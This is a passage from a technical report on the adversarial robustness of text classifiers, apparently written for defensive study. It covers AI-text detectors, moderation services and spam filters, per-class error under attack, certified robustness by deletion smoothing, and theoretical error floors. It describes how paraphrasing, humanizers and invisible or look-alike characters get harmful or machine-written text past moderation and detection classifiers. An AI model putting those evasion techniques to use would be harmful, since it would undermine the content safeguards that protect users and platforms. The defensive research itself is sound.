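Park and Kim attribute the false positives to the rewriting rather than to a failure of the detector, because Claude had given the human texts its own sentence patterns. This explanation has some merit, since a human essay that a model has reworded may no longer belong fully to the human class. But the rewriting alone does not determine which class suffers, because another detector in their comparison, SeqXGPT, flagged only 10% of the same paraphrased human texts while missing 32% of the machine texts.

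In content moderation, paraphrase mostly had the opposite effect. Achara and Chhabra used GPT-3.5's paraphrases to test moderation services from OpenAI, Jigsaw (Perspective), Google and Clarifai. Paraphrasing mainly changed verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", except with Google's service, where verdicts changed about as often in each direction. Only 35% of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had rated unsafe were still rated unsafe after paraphrasing.

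The examples suggest that politer wording causes the imbalance. GPT-3.5 changed "ignorant" to "uninformed" and "crap" to "low-quality products". Such changes lower the scores of harmless and harmful comments alike, but a lower score can change the classification only of a comment that was above the threshold. Nearly all the new errors are therefore harmful comments classified as harmless.

Achara and Chhabra also measured how much the overall share of flagged comments changed. The table gives the range over their five sets of comments.

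| Service | Change after paraphrase (percentage points) | Change after back-translation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20–32 | 5–6 |
| Perspective | 7–14 | 1–3 |
| Google | 9–17 | 3–6 |
| Clarifai | 5–13 | 2–3 |

Opposite changes cancel out in this measure. If a paraphraser turned 10% of comments from unsafe to safe and another 10% from safe to unsafe, the result would be zero, so Google's figures may understate how often its verdicts changed. Back-translation had a small effect because the experimenters back-translated only one sentence of each comment.

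These figures are not miss rates, because they are based on the comments that a service flagged rather than those that were truly harmful. Some new "safe" verdicts were also correct because the paraphrase had removed the harm. But most of the hand-checked comments were still harmful after paraphrasing, so the removal of harm can explain only part of a drop from 100% to 35%.

### Does anyone alter the other class?

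The usual defence of one-sided tests is that only the people who produce one class of text have a motive to change it. Spammers disguise spam, but banks have no reason to disguise their statements. Someone who submits a machine-written essay may pay for a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, while a student who wrote the essay has no reason to use one. On this view, tests don't need to alter human text because no attacker would do so.

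Recent tests still follow this design. *IdeaLens* (2026) measured detection on eight collections of humanized or otherwise attacked machine text. It measured false positives separately, on 10,000 unaltered web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and its detector flagged 0.01% of them. On machine text with look-alike letters, the detection rates of the systems it compared ranged from 4% to 100%. The low false positive rate is strong evidence that the detector rarely flags unaltered human writing, but the test doesn't show how often a system that catches 100% of the machine texts with look-alike letters would also flag human texts that contain them.

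The defence is sound for the miss rate because, at a fixed threshold, the share of altered machine texts that a detector misses does not depend on what happens to human texts. One-sided AUROC is also correct if human texts are never altered, in which case invisible characters would reveal cheating.

Honest writers also alter their texts when they run grammar checkers, translate their own drafts or paste text between programs that reformat it. Shill and Nandi cite an experiment by Saha and Feizi in which one detector flagged 6.8% of human texts before a language model lightly edited them and 40.9% afterwards. In Shill and Nandi's own results on DetectRL, back-translation raised RADAR's one-sided AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96, but the two-sided figure was 0.55, and RADAR flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts. A student who drafts an essay in one language and translates it into another may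 produce similar text.

Such alterations matter even if they are rare, because the false positive rate is so low without them. Suppose that 1% of human documents contain enough invisible characters to trigger the log-likelihood detector. Its false positive rate would roughly double, from 1% to about 2% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98%).

The 98% may not apply to ordinary documents. RAID's method inserts so many invisible characters that almost no three neighbouring characters of the original remain together. A document that picks up a few from a web page changes far less, and Shill and Nandi did not test lower rates. Their finding that misspellings and changes of spacing rarely caused false positives also limits the reply. Heavy character changes and rewriting by software put honest writers at the greatest risk in these tests.

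A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting R̃_0 and R̃_1 separately for each alteration, at one fixed threshold. An operator can then combine them with an estimate of how often texts in each class are altered that way. An operator who believes that honest writers never alter their texts this way can still use the clean false positive rate.

### Unequal spread and unequal numbers

So far, each alteration has moved a whole class in one direction. An attacker who searches for errors moves each class toward the threshold. The simplest account of what follows uses a linear classifier, which computes a score w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b from numerical features of the input. If an attacker may change each feature by at most ε, the score can change by at most:

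ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)

This limit is the same for every input. If it is 1 in the score example, the attacker can raise the false positive rate to 9.2% and the miss rate to 62.8% at the same time, whereas a shared shift always lowers one of the two rates.

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of training a classifier to resist attacks, using a model with two equally common classes. Both classes have normally distributed features, but one is more spread out. They proved that the linear classifier with the lowest overall worst-case risk makes more errors on clean inputs from the spread-out class, and fewer on those from the compact class, than the classifier with the lowest ordinary risk.

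Suppose benign scores have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, abusive scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and an attacker can move any score by 1.

| Threshold chosen for the lowest | Value | Benign flagged: clean | Benign flagged: attacked | Abusive missed: clean | Abusive missed: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall clean risk | −0.34 | 4.8% | 25.5% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| Overall worst-case risk | 0.24 | 1.3% | 10.8% | 18.9% | 35.2% |

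Optimizing for the attack lowers the average worst-case risk from 25.3% to 23.0%, so the filter is more robust on average. But the worst-case miss rate rises by ten percentage points. Under attack, many benign texts have scores clustered just above the old threshold. Raising the threshold corrects more errors on these texts than it adds on abusive ones, whose scores are more spread out.

Unequal numbers can have a similar effect even if both classes are equally spread out. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analysed this case. Suppose that the scores have means −μ and μ and a standard deviation of 1, and that the negative class is R times as common as the positive one. The threshold with the lowest overall clean risk is:

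t = ln R / (2μ)

An attacker who can move scores by e can shift the class means to −(μ − e) and μ − e. The threshold with the lowest overall worst-case risk is therefore ln R / [2(μ − e)], which lies further into the rare class than it would without an attack. The closer together the attacker can push the classes, the more this threshold depends on which class is more common.

In Hu and colleagues' example, the common class is about 7.4 times as large as the rare one, so ln R = 2. The input has 4 strong features and 48 weak ones. The best ordinary classifier uses all of them, which gives μ = 4, a threshold of 0.25 and a clean error rate below 0.1% on both classes. The best robust classifier has to ignore the weak features because an attacker could reverse them. This lowers μ to 2, and the attacker can remove 1.5 of that. The threshold becomes 2/(2 × 0.5) = 2, which equals the average score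 of the rare class. On clean inputs, the robust classifier therefore misclassifies half of the rare class but less than 0.1% of the common class.

This result depends on the shape of the distributions. Hu and colleagues found that class imbalance has a different effect when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. Word counts in text are often closer to this than to a bell curve. The formulas therefore show how robust training can sacrifice accuracy on one class, but they can't be used to predict how much accuracy a particular text filter will lose.

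One remedy is to give the classes different perturbation budgets during training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Taming the Long Tail* that, in a similar model, a suitably larger budget for the rare class moves the threshold back to the midpoint and makes the two error rates equal. The required difference in budget grows roughly with the square root of ln R. On an unbalanced set of images in 100 categories, adding the method to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for the rarer 80% of categories from 13.3% to 16.3%. For text, the equivalent would be to allow more edits to the rare class's training examples, provided the extra edits do not change their labels.

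### The risk of the worst class

If a classifier has many classes, a single figure can give the risk of the class that suffers most. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) defines the worst-class robust risk as the largest worst-case risk of any class, which in this report's notation is the maximum of W_y over all y.

The idea came from work on small photographs, and the early figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist attacks. Its error rate on clean pictures rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Under attack, it misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars, although the training data contained equal numbers of each. Li and Liu reported a classifier whose accuracy under attack averaged 46% but was only 23% on its worst class. Their training method repeatedly checks the loss on each class and gives more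 weight to classes with high losses.

The pattern persists in newer comparisons. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) computed a guaranteed average resistance to perturbation for each class in 22 image classifiers. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 classifiers for small photographs. Classifiers with higher average robustness also tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes. Part of that may be arithmetic, since raising all the scores can widen the differences between them.

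For a filter with two classes, the worst-class risk can be misleading. At the start of the score example, the error rate is 1% for innocent people and 25% for the other class, so the worst-class risk is 25%. When both classes shift up by 1, the rates become 9.2% and 4.7%. The worst-class risk falls to 9.2%, even though the filter flags nine times as many innocent people.

An operator who caps false positives at 1% has decided that the two errors are not equally bad. A better summary divides each class's error rate by the highest rate the operator will accept for that class and reports the larger result. With limits of 1% for false positives and 30% for misses, the clean filter scores 1.0, exactly at its limit. It scores 9.2 after the upward shift and 2.1 after a downward shift of the same size, because it then misses 62.8% of abusive texts.

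## Proving a bound on the errors of a given classifier

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer on a text and on every text within a stated distance of it. If B_r(x) is the set of texts within r edits of x, a certificate of radius r asserts that:

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in B_r(x)

The certified radius of a text x is the largest r for which the method can prove that no perturbation of size up to r changes the classifier's answer. The proof does not show that the answer is correct. A filter that flags everything has an unlimited certified radius for every text, so testers report certified accuracy, which is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given value.

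A text without a certificate may still be safe, so the share of uncertified texts is only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Attacks give a lower bound, because a text that survives one may still be unsafe. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to 1,000 film reviews in which an attacker could replace words with similar ones. One network, trained with certification in mind, withstood the attack on 75.0% of the reviews, and the proof covered 74.2%. Its worst-case risk on those reviews is therefore between 25.0% and 25.8%. For a similar network trained on randomly altered reviews, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, so its worst-case risk could be anywhere from 64.8% to 99.7%.

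### Early proofs for word substitution

The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test, so Jia and colleagues used interval bounds. For each number in a word's vector, the program finds the smallest and largest values among the permitted replacements, then computes the resulting range after each operation in the network. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 1 and 3, then 2a − b lies between −3 and 1. If the final range of scores is entirely on the correct side of the threshold, no combination of replacements can cause an error.

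The ranges are often too wide, because the program treats each quantity as if it varied independently. If a is between 0 and 1, for example, the program would put a − a between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. This excess width can build up from layer to layer, and the method certified only 0.1% of reviews for a normally trained network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow, which lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

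SAFER, the synonym-voting method described earlier, treats the classifier as a black box. Its proof uses the overlap between the perturbation sets of synonyms. For each word x, q_x is the smallest share of its perturbation set that it has in common with the set of any one synonym. If an attacker may replace R words, Ye and colleagues multiply the R smallest values of q_x in the text and subtract the product from 1. The result, q_X, is the most that any label's share of the vote can change. The leading label could lose q_X while the runner-up gains q_X, so the attacker cannot change the answer if the lead exceeds 2q_X. With two replaceable words whose overlaps are 0.95 and 0.9, q_X is 0.145, and the lead must exceed 29 percentage points.

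Larger perturbation sets overlap more but contain worse synonyms. With a small network, certified accuracy on film reviews was 65.6% for sets of up to 20 words, 81.2% for 100 and 65.1% for 1,000. Certified accuracy reached 87.35% with BERT. An ordinary BERT classifier correctly classified 91% of unaltered reviews but only 20.1% of reviews under attack.

Both proofs assume that the attacker uses only the listed replacements. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that such a certificate no longer holds if the attacker inserts a single word.

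### Voting over randomly shortened texts

RS-Del, a method that Huang and colleagues developed for malware detection, covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. It uses randomized smoothing, the same voting approach as SAFER:

1. Delete each token of the text independently with probability p, and keep the rest in order.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on the shortened text.
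3. Repeat many times and return the label with the most votes.

The whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. Let μ be the probability that the base classifier votes for the winning label on a random shortened text, and let ν be the share of votes required to win. With two labels and a simple majority, ν is 0.5.

Computing μ exactly is infeasible for a long text, so Huang and colleagues use 1,000 shortened texts to choose the label and another 4,000 to compute a binomial lower confidence bound on μ. If the base classifier assigns that label to all 4,000, the 95% lower bound is 0.9993. They also train the base classifier on shortened texts, since a classifier trained only on complete texts generally does poorly on shortened ones.

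### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose a spammer changes "claim your free prize now" to "claim your fr33 prize now". The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest list of tokens that appears in both in the same order, here "claim your prize now". If the mechanism deletes "free" from the first text and "fr33" from the second, it leaves a random subsequence of those four words in each case. The probability that the base classifier returns a given label is then the same for both texts.

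More generally, let a be the number of tokens in the original text x that are outside the common subsequence, and let b be the number of such tokens in the altered text x'.

- The mechanism deletes all a tokens from x with probability pᵃ. All other outcomes together have probability 1 − pᵃ, so they contribute at most that much to μ.
- The outcomes in which all a tokens disappear therefore contribute at least μ − 1 + pᵃ. Dividing by pᵃ gives the winning label's minimum share of votes on random shortenings of the common subsequence.
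- The mechanism deletes all b tokens from x' with probability pᵇ, which leads to the same random shortenings.

Even if every other vote on x' goes against the label, its share μ' satisfies:

μ' ≥ pᵇ⁻ᵃ · (μ − 1 + pᵃ)

If the attacker substitutes r tokens, the length stays the same and a = b ≤ r, so:

μ' ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ

With μ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, one substitution leaves at least 89.0% of the vote, one insertion at least 89.1% and one deletion at least 98.9%. Substitutions give the lowest bound, and Huang and colleagues prove that this holds for any mixture of r edits. The label keeps its lead if μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ν. Solving for the largest whole number r gives the certified radius:

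r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With μ = 0.99, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.51 / log 0.9 ≈ 6.4, so the radius is 6. Even a unanimous vote would give only 6.6, so the radius cannot exceed 6 at this deletion rate. After seven substitutions, the mechanism removes all the new words only 47.8% of the time, and the original vote does not limit how the base classifier votes the rest of the time.

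A higher deletion rate raises this limit to 13 edits at p = 0.95 and 68 at p = 0.99, but leaves the base classifier less text to classify. At p = 0.5, certifying even one edit would require a unanimous vote.

Deletions alone are enough because they can remove any difference between the two texts. Deleting an inserted word removes the difference it made, and deleting the old word from one text and the new word from the other does the same for a substitution. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the random alterations must match the attacker's. The mechanism only has to produce similar distributions from similar texts. For r substitutions, the total variation distance between the two distributions of shortened texts is at most 1 − pʳ.

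The radius can be much larger if the attacker has fewer options. With the same values of μ, ν and p, the guarantee holds for up to 37 deletions if the attacker can only delete words.

### Certified radii for text

CERT-ED applies the method to words and extends it to more than two classes. If μ_1 is a lower bound on the leading label's share and μ_2 an upper bound on the runner-up's, the radius is:

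r = ⌊log(1 − (μ_1 − μ_2)/2) / log p⌋

The formula allows the leader to lose, and the runner-up to gain, up to 1 − pʳ of the vote.

An edit here is a change to one whole word, where a word is anything between two spaces. Splitting a word with a space therefore counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion.

The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and, in brackets, the median certified radius in words. The base classifier was RoBERTa.

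| Task | Average words | No smoothing | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% (2) | 91.7% (3) | 87.8% (3) | 25.1% (0) |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 89.6% (1) | 88.3% (2) | 85.6% (3) | 68.0% (6) |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% (3) | 97.8% (6) | 97.8% (10) | 84.2% (25) |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.9% (3) | 98.3% (6) | 96.1% (10) | 86.9% (19) |
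| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 95.6% (2) | 93.2% (5) | 92.1% (8) | 85.8% (16) |

The spam filter loses almost no accuracy when given only a twentieth of each email, presumably because signs of spam occur throughout the message. Film reviews have smaller radii, and Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective. At p = 0.99, a 38-word news item loses every word about two-thirds of the time, and accuracy falls to that of guessing among four topics.

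Smoothing also helped against actual attacks. Under attack by TextFooler, the unsmoothed spam filter classified 36.2% of emails correctly, and the smoothed one, at p = 0.9, classified 95.5% correctly. For film reviews, the figures were 8.0% and 54.0%. These comparisons may overstate the benefit of smoothing, because the experimenters counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes, and each query to a smoothed classifier takes longer.

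### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate is a compromise between short texts, which cannot spare many words, and long ones, which can. In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues let the rate rise with the number of words |x|:

ψ(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|)

They set p_min to 0.9 and k to about a tenth of the average length. For spam, k is 22, so an email of up to 220 words has a deletion rate of 90%, while one of 1,000 words has a rate of 97.8%, which leaves 22 words on average.

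Insertions and deletions make the proof harder because they change the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. The program has to compare votes at two different rates, so the simple formula for the radius no longer applies. For each possible radius, it calculates bounds for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and stops when a combination might change the answer. These bounds depend only on the lengths of the two texts and their common subsequence, so the program does not have to list the altered texts.

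A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius at a required level of certified accuracy. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and the mean certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified texts.

| Task | No smoothing | CERT-ED, p = 0.9 | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
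|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius for spam and unreliable news, but lowers accuracy by about one percentage point for spam and three for unreliable news. It has little effect on the radius for the two review tasks. Yelp ratings remain hard to certify, since their mean radius is below one word even with the best method.

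### From certificates to the error rates of each class

Let C_y(r) be the share of class-y texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. No attack within r edits can cause an error on any of these texts, so the worst-case risk of the class satisfies:

W_y ≤ 1 − C_y(r)

A tester who estimates this bound has to allow for two sources of sampling error. If 170 of 200 abusive texts are classified correctly and certified, the estimated bound is 15%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 21%. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong at the usual confidence level. The tester can reduce that chance to 0.1% with little effect on the radius, which is still 6 with 4,000 unanimous votes and p = 0.9.

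The same certificates limit the average-case risk. If alterations come from a random kernel K_y, an error requires either a text outside the certified group or an alteration of more than r edits. Hence:

R̃_y ≤ 1 − C_y(r) + P(more than r edits | Y = y)

Suppose each text has 40 words and the kernel changes each word independently with probability 0.05. The chance of more than six changes is about 0.3%, so a class with C_y(6) = 85% has an average-case risk of at most 15.3%. If the radius stays at six, this added chance rises to 23% for 100-word texts and 88% for 200-word texts. If the 5% rate applies to characters instead of words, as in the word-filter example, 83% of texts with 40 five-letter words have more than six changed words.

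The tables above average over classes, so they can hide a class with no protection. *RS-Del* and *AdaptDel* both acknowledge that smoothing can affect the accuracy of some classes more than others. The word filter is an extreme case. Abusive texts contain at most one listed word, and at p = 0.9 that word survives in 10% of the shortened texts. The other 90% of the votes are for "benign", so the smoothed filter misses every abusive text and flags no benign one. Every benign text has a certified radius of at least 4. When abusive texts are rare, the filter's certified accuracy at four edits is therefore close to 100%, although C_1(4) is zero.

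### Different thresholds for different classes

An operator can lower the share of positive votes that the smoothed classifier needs to flag a text. If this share is τ, then ν is τ for the positive class and 1 − τ for the negative class. With p = 0.9 and unanimous votes, both classes have a radius of 6 at τ = 0.5. Lowering τ to 0.25 increases the radius to 13 for the positive class and reduces it to 2 for the negative class.

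For the word filter, setting τ to 0.05 restores the original error rates of 10% and 2%, because a listed word gets 10% of the votes. The certified radius of the abusive texts is still zero because changing one word is enough to get them past the filter.

Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off on Windows programs, not text, deleting each byte with a probability of 99.5%. They adjusted the base classifier's threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%.

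| Share of votes needed to flag | Malicious files missed | Median radius, malicious | Median radius, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 bytes | 1 byte |

They argue that attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. As with one-sided tests, the argument is weaker for text, because honest writers alter their texts too. Most messages are also too short for radii of this size. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a 228-word email would shrink to about one word.

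### Objections to certificates

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs the base classifier alone gets no protection from it. CERT-ED took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds, depending on the task, to classify and certify each text on a data-centre graphics processor. The proof also assumes that the vote shares are known exactly, but a working filter has to estimate them from a sample. In the example with μ = 0.99, six substitutions could reduce the label's true share to 52.1%. A vote over 1,000 shortened texts would then go against that label about 9% of the time.

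A certificate also covers edits that change the correct label. If a sentiment classifier's certificate for "He likes cats" covers "He hates cats", the classifier gives both the same answer and must get one of them wrong. The bound on W_y compares every answer with the original label, so a large radius can be a defect for short texts. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues avoid much of this problem by allowing only substitutions of similar words, but their certificates don't cover insertions and misspellings. Certificates for any kind of edit make more sense for long texts whose class does not depend on a few words.

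Many realistic alterations also lie far outside the certified radius. A radius of 6 covers appending "Thanks for your time." to a spam message, which adds four words. But a paraphrase may change most of the words in a message, and invisible characters can change every word unless the filter strips them before the vote.

Beyond the radius, smoothing may help or harm. Huang and colleagues tested malware detectors against an attack that appends about two megabytes of material from harmless programs, much as a spammer might pad a message with innocent words. Smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 54% on one dataset but raised it from 76% to 100% on the other.

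## Limits that no classifier can beat

A certificate bounds the errors of one classifier. Some errors are unavoidable with any classifier, because a few edits can turn an abusive text and a benign one into the same string. The classifier has to give that string a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two originals.

### Eight texts and one edit

Suppose a filter receives only eight equally likely texts, four abusive and four benign. The abusive text "you rat" and the benign text "your cat" are two character edits apart, and every other pair of one abusive and one benign text is at least three edits apart. An adversary may make one edit to any text before it reaches the filter.

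Without the adversary, a filter could label all eight texts correctly. But inserting an r turns the abusive text "you rat" into "your rat", and replacing the c with an r turns the benign text "your cat" into the same string. If the filter flags "your rat", the adversary can get the benign text flagged, and if it doesn't, the adversary can get the abusive text past it. The filter must therefore fail on at least one of the eight texts, so the worst-case risk is at least 1/8. Each text makes up a quarter of its class, so W_0 + W_1 is at least 1/4.

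Both texts can also become "you cat". The table shows the worst-case risks for each way of labelling the two shared strings, assuming that the filter makes no other errors.

| Shared strings that the filter flags | Benign texts flagged (W_0) | Abusive texts missed (W_1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Only one of them | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the filter gives both shared strings a score of 0.5. With a threshold just below 0.5, all the unavoidable error is in the benign class, and with a threshold just above 0.5, it is all in the abusive class. No threshold brings the sum of the two classes' error rates below 25%. Labelling both strings by a coin toss would split the error evenly, at 12.5% for each class.

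### The general formula

In a larger collection, one abusive text may conflict with several benign ones, so counting the unavoidable errors requires a matching between the classes. Each class has a total probability of one, spread over its texts. A matching divides this probability into pieces and pairs each abusive piece with a benign piece of the same size. If the budget is ε edits per text, perturbation can turn two texts at most 2ε edits apart into the same string, because the edits can be split between them.

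D_ε(P_0, P_1) is the smallest share of probability that any matching leaves in pairs more than 2ε edits apart. Finding the best matching is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed that for two equally common classes, the lowest worst-case risk of any classifier is:

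min over f of ½(W_0 + W_1) = ½(1 − D_ε(P_0, P_1))

In the eight-text example, the best matching puts "you rat" with "your cat", each of which has a quarter of its class's probability. The other three-quarters is in distant pairs, so D_1 = 3/4 and the floor is 1/8. With a budget of zero, only identical texts can be matched, so D_0 is the total variation distance and the formula gives the floor for unaltered texts.

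Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof in two halves. The first shows that no classifier can do better. In any matching, if two paired texts are at most 2ε edits apart, both can become the same string, so any classifier fails on at least one of them. W_0 + W_1 is therefore at least the share of probability in such pairs, which is 1 − D_ε for the best matching.

The second half finds a classifier that reaches this limit. For a set of texts A, let A^2ε be the set of all texts within 2ε edits of some member of A. Strassen's theorem gives another expression for the same quantity:

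D_ε(P_0, P_1) = max over A of [P_1(A) − P_0(A^2ε)]

Suppose a classifier flags every text within ε edits of the best set A. An abusive text in A stays flagged after any ε edits, so W_1 ≤ 1 − P_1(A). An adversary can get a benign text flagged only if ε edits bring it within ε edits of A, which means the text is in A^2ε, so W_0 ≤ P_0(A^2ε). Adding the two inequalities gives W_0 + W_1 ≤ 1 − D_ε, which matches the lower limit.

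If all the texts are equally likely, the result is the König–Egerváry theorem about networks. In this network, a line joins an abusive text and a benign text if both can become the same string. The largest number of lines, no two of which share a text, equals the smallest number of texts that touch every line. The best classifier makes errors only on those texts.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the exact minimum error under attack for two normally distributed classes with equal spread. In the earlier score example, with means of 0 and 3, the two error rates add up to at least 62% for any rule that uses only the score if an attacker can move any score by 1. A threshold of 1.5 achieves this minimum, with an error rate of 31% for each class. The original threshold of 2.33 gives a sum of 72%.

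### When one class is more common

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extended the formula to classes of unequal size. Suppose that benign texts are T times as common as abusive ones. Each piece of benign probability can then be matched with up to T times as much abusive probability. Let M_T be the largest share of the abusive class that such a matching can put in pairs at most 2ε edits apart. For every classifier:

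T · W_0 + W_1 ≥ M_T

The lowest overall worst-case risk is M_T / (T + 1). In the eight-text example, if 5% of texts are abusive, T is 19, M_T is still 1/4, and the lowest overall risk is 1.25%. The filter reaches this minimum by letting "you rat" through. Protecting the abusive class would raise the overall risk to 23.75%, so an operator who minimizes overall risk puts all the unavoidable error on the rare class.

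The inequality holds for any T of at least 1, whatever the real class frequencies, and a suitable T can show a trade-off between the two risks that is not apparent from their plain sum. Suppose "you rat" makes up 40% of abusive texts and "your cat" makes up 1% of benign ones. With T = 1, the inequality only requires the two risks to add up to at least 1%. With T = 40, it becomes 40 · W_0 + W_1 ≥ 40%. A filter that never flags a benign text must then miss at least 40% of abusive texts, and one with a worst-case false positive rate of 0.5% must miss at least 20%.

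With three classes, the most robust classifier can be one that never predicts one of them. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) describe three overlapping bell-shaped classes in a row, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. A classifier that never predicts the middle class misclassifies every input from it, but has a lower worst-case risk than the classifier with the lowest clean risk. They also prove that for two bell-shaped classes of unequal size, no classifier minimizes both the clean and the worst-case risk, so more data or better training cannot remove this trade-off.

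### Worst-case risk as a shift in the distribution

Worst-case risk also has a meaning that involves no attacker. The distance W_∞(P, Q), which is unrelated to the risk W_y despite the similar notation, is the smallest δ for which someone could rearrange P into Q without moving any probability farther than δ. Pydi and Jog prove that altering each text within ε has the same worst-case effect as moving the whole class distribution within ε in this distance:

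W_y = max over Q with W_∞(P_y, Q) ≤ ε of Q(f(x') ≠ y)

Any kernel that makes at most ε edits turns P_y into such a Q, so the maximum over Q is at least the maximum over kernels. Conversely, a plan for rearranging P_y into Q specifies how much of the probability of each text x goes to each x'. Dividing these amounts by P_y(x) gives a kernel within the budget that turns P_y into Q and therefore gives the same error rate. The two maxima are therefore equal.

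W_y is the highest error rate that class y could reach if its texts changed over time, whether through an attack, a new keyboard or a new fashion in spelling, and no text changed by more than ε edits. It does not cover a change in which 1% of senders completely rewrite their messages, because those messages change by more than ε edits. A limit on the average number of edits would cover some such changes. For example, an average of one edit per text allows ten edits to one text in ten if the others stay unchanged. An average limit permits every change that the same limit on each text permits, so the worst-case risk under it is at least as high.

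The earlier floor for fixed kernels used the total variation distance between the altered classes. Pydi and Jog show that D_ε is the smallest distance an adversary can reach by moving each text by at most ε. In the eight-text example, changing both "you rat" and "your cat" to "your rat" lowers the distance from 1 to 3/4. Every filter's error rates then add up to at least 25%, so the adversary can choose these changes without knowing the filter.

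### Which assumptions hold for strings

Pydi and Jog's first proof assumes that inputs are points in a Hilbert space, where one can add points and halve the distance between them. Strings do not form such a space. Bhagoji and colleagues assume much less. They give each text x a set N(x) of permitted alterations, and two texts conflict if their sets share a member. Their technical conditions hold for strings because two different strings are at least one edit apart.

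When the edit budget ε is a whole number, the perturbation sets of two texts overlap exactly when the texts are at most 2ε edits apart. In that case, a shortest series of edits from one text to the other passes through a string within ε edits of both. The condition can fail for a fractional budget. For example, a budget of 0.5 permits no edits, so the sets of two texts one edit apart don't overlap, although the formula implies that they do.

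Pydi and Jog's result on total variation requires a "midpoint property", which means that any two points have a third exactly halfway between them. Strings an odd number of edits apart have no such midpoint. The proof still works for whole-number budgets, because it needs only a string within ε edits of both. Pydi and Jog state the risk formula without the midpoint property, but the case of a budget of half an edit shows that the formula also needs such a string to exist.

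For other kinds of alteration, a tester should look for a string that texts from both classes can become, instead of measuring the distance between the texts. If the adversary can only delete characters, "free" and "tree" conflict because both can become "ree", although no series of deletions turns one into the other. An evaluation that alters only abusive texts can have a lower floor than one that alters both classes with the same budget, because a conflict then arises only when an abusive text can become an unaltered benign text. In the eight-text example, one edit cannot turn "you rat" into "your cat", so the floor falls to zero.

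If the edit budget is large enough, no classifier has a lower worst-case risk than a coin toss. For example, if no text is longer than 40 characters, any two texts are at most 40 edits apart, so D_20 is zero and a budget of 20 edits is enough.

### The limit when rare failures are acceptable

The worst-case floor counts every text that can fail, however unlikely the failure. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study a more lenient test, which a prediction passes if it is correct and at most a share κ of random alterations change it. This test is close to the tolerance-based risk described earlier, with κ as the tolerance.

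Even on unaltered inputs, no classifier can have an error rate below the Bayes error, which comes from inputs that may belong to more than one class. If a comment is abusive 70% of the time and benign 30% of the time, the best label for it is wrong 30% of the time. Requiring robustness can raise the minimum error further, because similar inputs must then have the same label even when their most likely classes differ.

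Zhang and Sun prove that the highest possible accuracy on the lenient test lies between the highest possible worst-case accuracy and the highest possible clean accuracy, and that it does not fall as κ grows. Under the best classifier, an input that passes is safe from every alteration within a smaller limit. If an input consists of n numbers and the noise changes each by up to ε, the smaller limit is:

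ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

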